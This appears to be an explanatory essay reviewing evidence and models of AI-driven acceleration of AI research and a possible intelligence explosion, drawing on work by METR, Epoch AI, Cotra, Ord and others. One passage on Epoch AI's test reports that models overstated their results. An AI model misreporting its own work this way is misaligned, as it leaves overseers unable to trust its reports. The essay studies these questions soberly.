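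Scale-dependent innovations weaken this reply, because their benefits barely show in small experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute grows with them. On fixed hardware, progress would then stop no matter how many discoveries AI researchers made, though those discoveries would become useful once more chips were added.

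They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide here, because developers may have found methods that work best at large scale only because their growing compute gave them a reason to look for them. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since the leading companies have had little need for them.

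### More researchers or faster ones

Even with unlimited compute, 900 researchers don't make discoveries 900 times as fast as one, so the growth equation raises research input to the power λ. If research input rises 30-fold and λ is 0.6, progress becomes about 8 times as fast.

METR saw these limits when it had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but found almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars. Interviews with human contestants suggested that their labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agents'.

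The agents' result comes from a single run, and it is weak evidence of how many discoveries were left. The agents ran out of improvements that they could find, but the human contestants' returns declined more slowly, which suggests that there were more to find. More copies of the same agent would mostly have repeated the same searches, while a more capable agent might have found other improvements.

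### The time between generations

Training a leading model can take months, and a better AI researcher can't start work until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could use a factor of 10 to train a more powerful model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish the training sooner.

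Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives this delay a bigger role. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, and shows that AI can't approach infinite capability by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Economists' models can miss this because they treat improvement as continuous.

Suppose a generation always takes three months, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After one year AI is about 1,000 times as capable, and after two years about 69 billion times. This growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is finite at every date. Ord argues that forecasters have neglected this kind of growth.

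If there is a ceiling, though, AI could reach it without approaching infinite growth. In the example with an r of 1.2 and no ceiling, the hundredth doubling would take about 46 minutes, which leaves little time to train anything. But a hundred doublings is a factor of 10³⁰, far beyond Forethought's highest estimate of how much software could improve. The twentieth doubling, which would bring the total improvement to about a millionfold, would take about eight days, which is demanding but easier to imagine. Ord's result therefore counts strongly against infinite growth but less strongly against a very fast millionfold improvement.

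### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The estimate draws on the model in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" and can be checked against that paper's figures. Naam says the estimate could be wrong, and still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

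Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- the returns to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or human staff. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

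They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. With returns of 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for progress to keep its pace, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

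The actual effect seems to be smaller. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

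The next table shows the result recalculated with other published estimates. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The low figure for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from work on small models by Gundlach's group, and the high figure is Anson Ho's recent best guess.

| Productivity gain from AI | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Strength of the loop | How many times too weak |
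|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4 | 3 | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.2 | Strong enough |

Naam's range of 5 to 10 is possible if AI has raised productivity only modestly. But the paper's inputs give a much smaller shortfall, and Ho's estimate removes it. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, which researchers have struggled to measure for pre-training.

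The calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. Each point probably adds more research effort now than it did in early 2025. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called its figures very loose and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

A feedback loop that is strong enough today may not stay that way, because AI will probably help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process.

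Some kinds of work on AI software also have little room for improvement, such as getting a program to use its chips more fully. AI agents are especially good at this work because a quick test shows whether a change helped. New network designs have much more room, but checking them takes larger experiments. AI could therefore produce an impressive acceleration by using up the discoveries that are easiest to check, while making much slower progress on the ones that matter most.

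### Evidence from Anthropic

The best direct evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

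METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the main conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the pace of progress:

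1. AI progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
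3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the same pace takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Cotra stresses that such a gain is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, rather than a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done.

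Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the second step. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives, though, and public data on this spending are scarce.

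If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in research labour has doubled the pace of progress. That is a large acceleration, but it also suggests steeply diminishing returns. Even maintaining that pace requires the gain from AI to keep growing. Cotra expects it will, and Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

### Can AI make the larger discoveries?

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI system Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. Patel cites this figure and argues that AI research suits the strengths AI has shown in mathematics, which are persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from different fields. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier because its parts already existed. If many discoveries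 are like this, AI systems could find them without a deep new theory.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

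The test covered only one method, so it can't show how often AI would succeed with others. It does suggest that AI could lead a quarter of a company's research work without making a quarter of its discoveries. A model can do a lot of useful engineering and still depend on people for the ideas that save the most compute.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

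A month later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's article *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been describing newer models, or may simply have given a more enthusiastic account than the one in the October report.

The statements can also both be true. Like the chip companies, Google DeepMind may need more and more research just to keep progress steady. If AI now does much of that additional research, it could be a major factor in the company's gains without speeding them up, because progress would have slowed without it. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that AI contributes little to research, but it is evidence that the feedback loop at Google DeepMind wasn't yet strong enough to more than offset diminishing returns.

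### From 2027 to 2040

Forecasts for automated research differ by more than a decade. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of that year. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of that schedule. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

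They also disagree about what happens once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that the explosion will be even faster than in the median scenario of Kokotajlo's team. They expect a software-driven explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that it would last for more than one. One order of magnitude is about three doublings, and r falls below 1 after about three doublings in the example with a ceiling a million times above the starting point. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right even if most possible improvements were still undiscovered when the acceleration ended.
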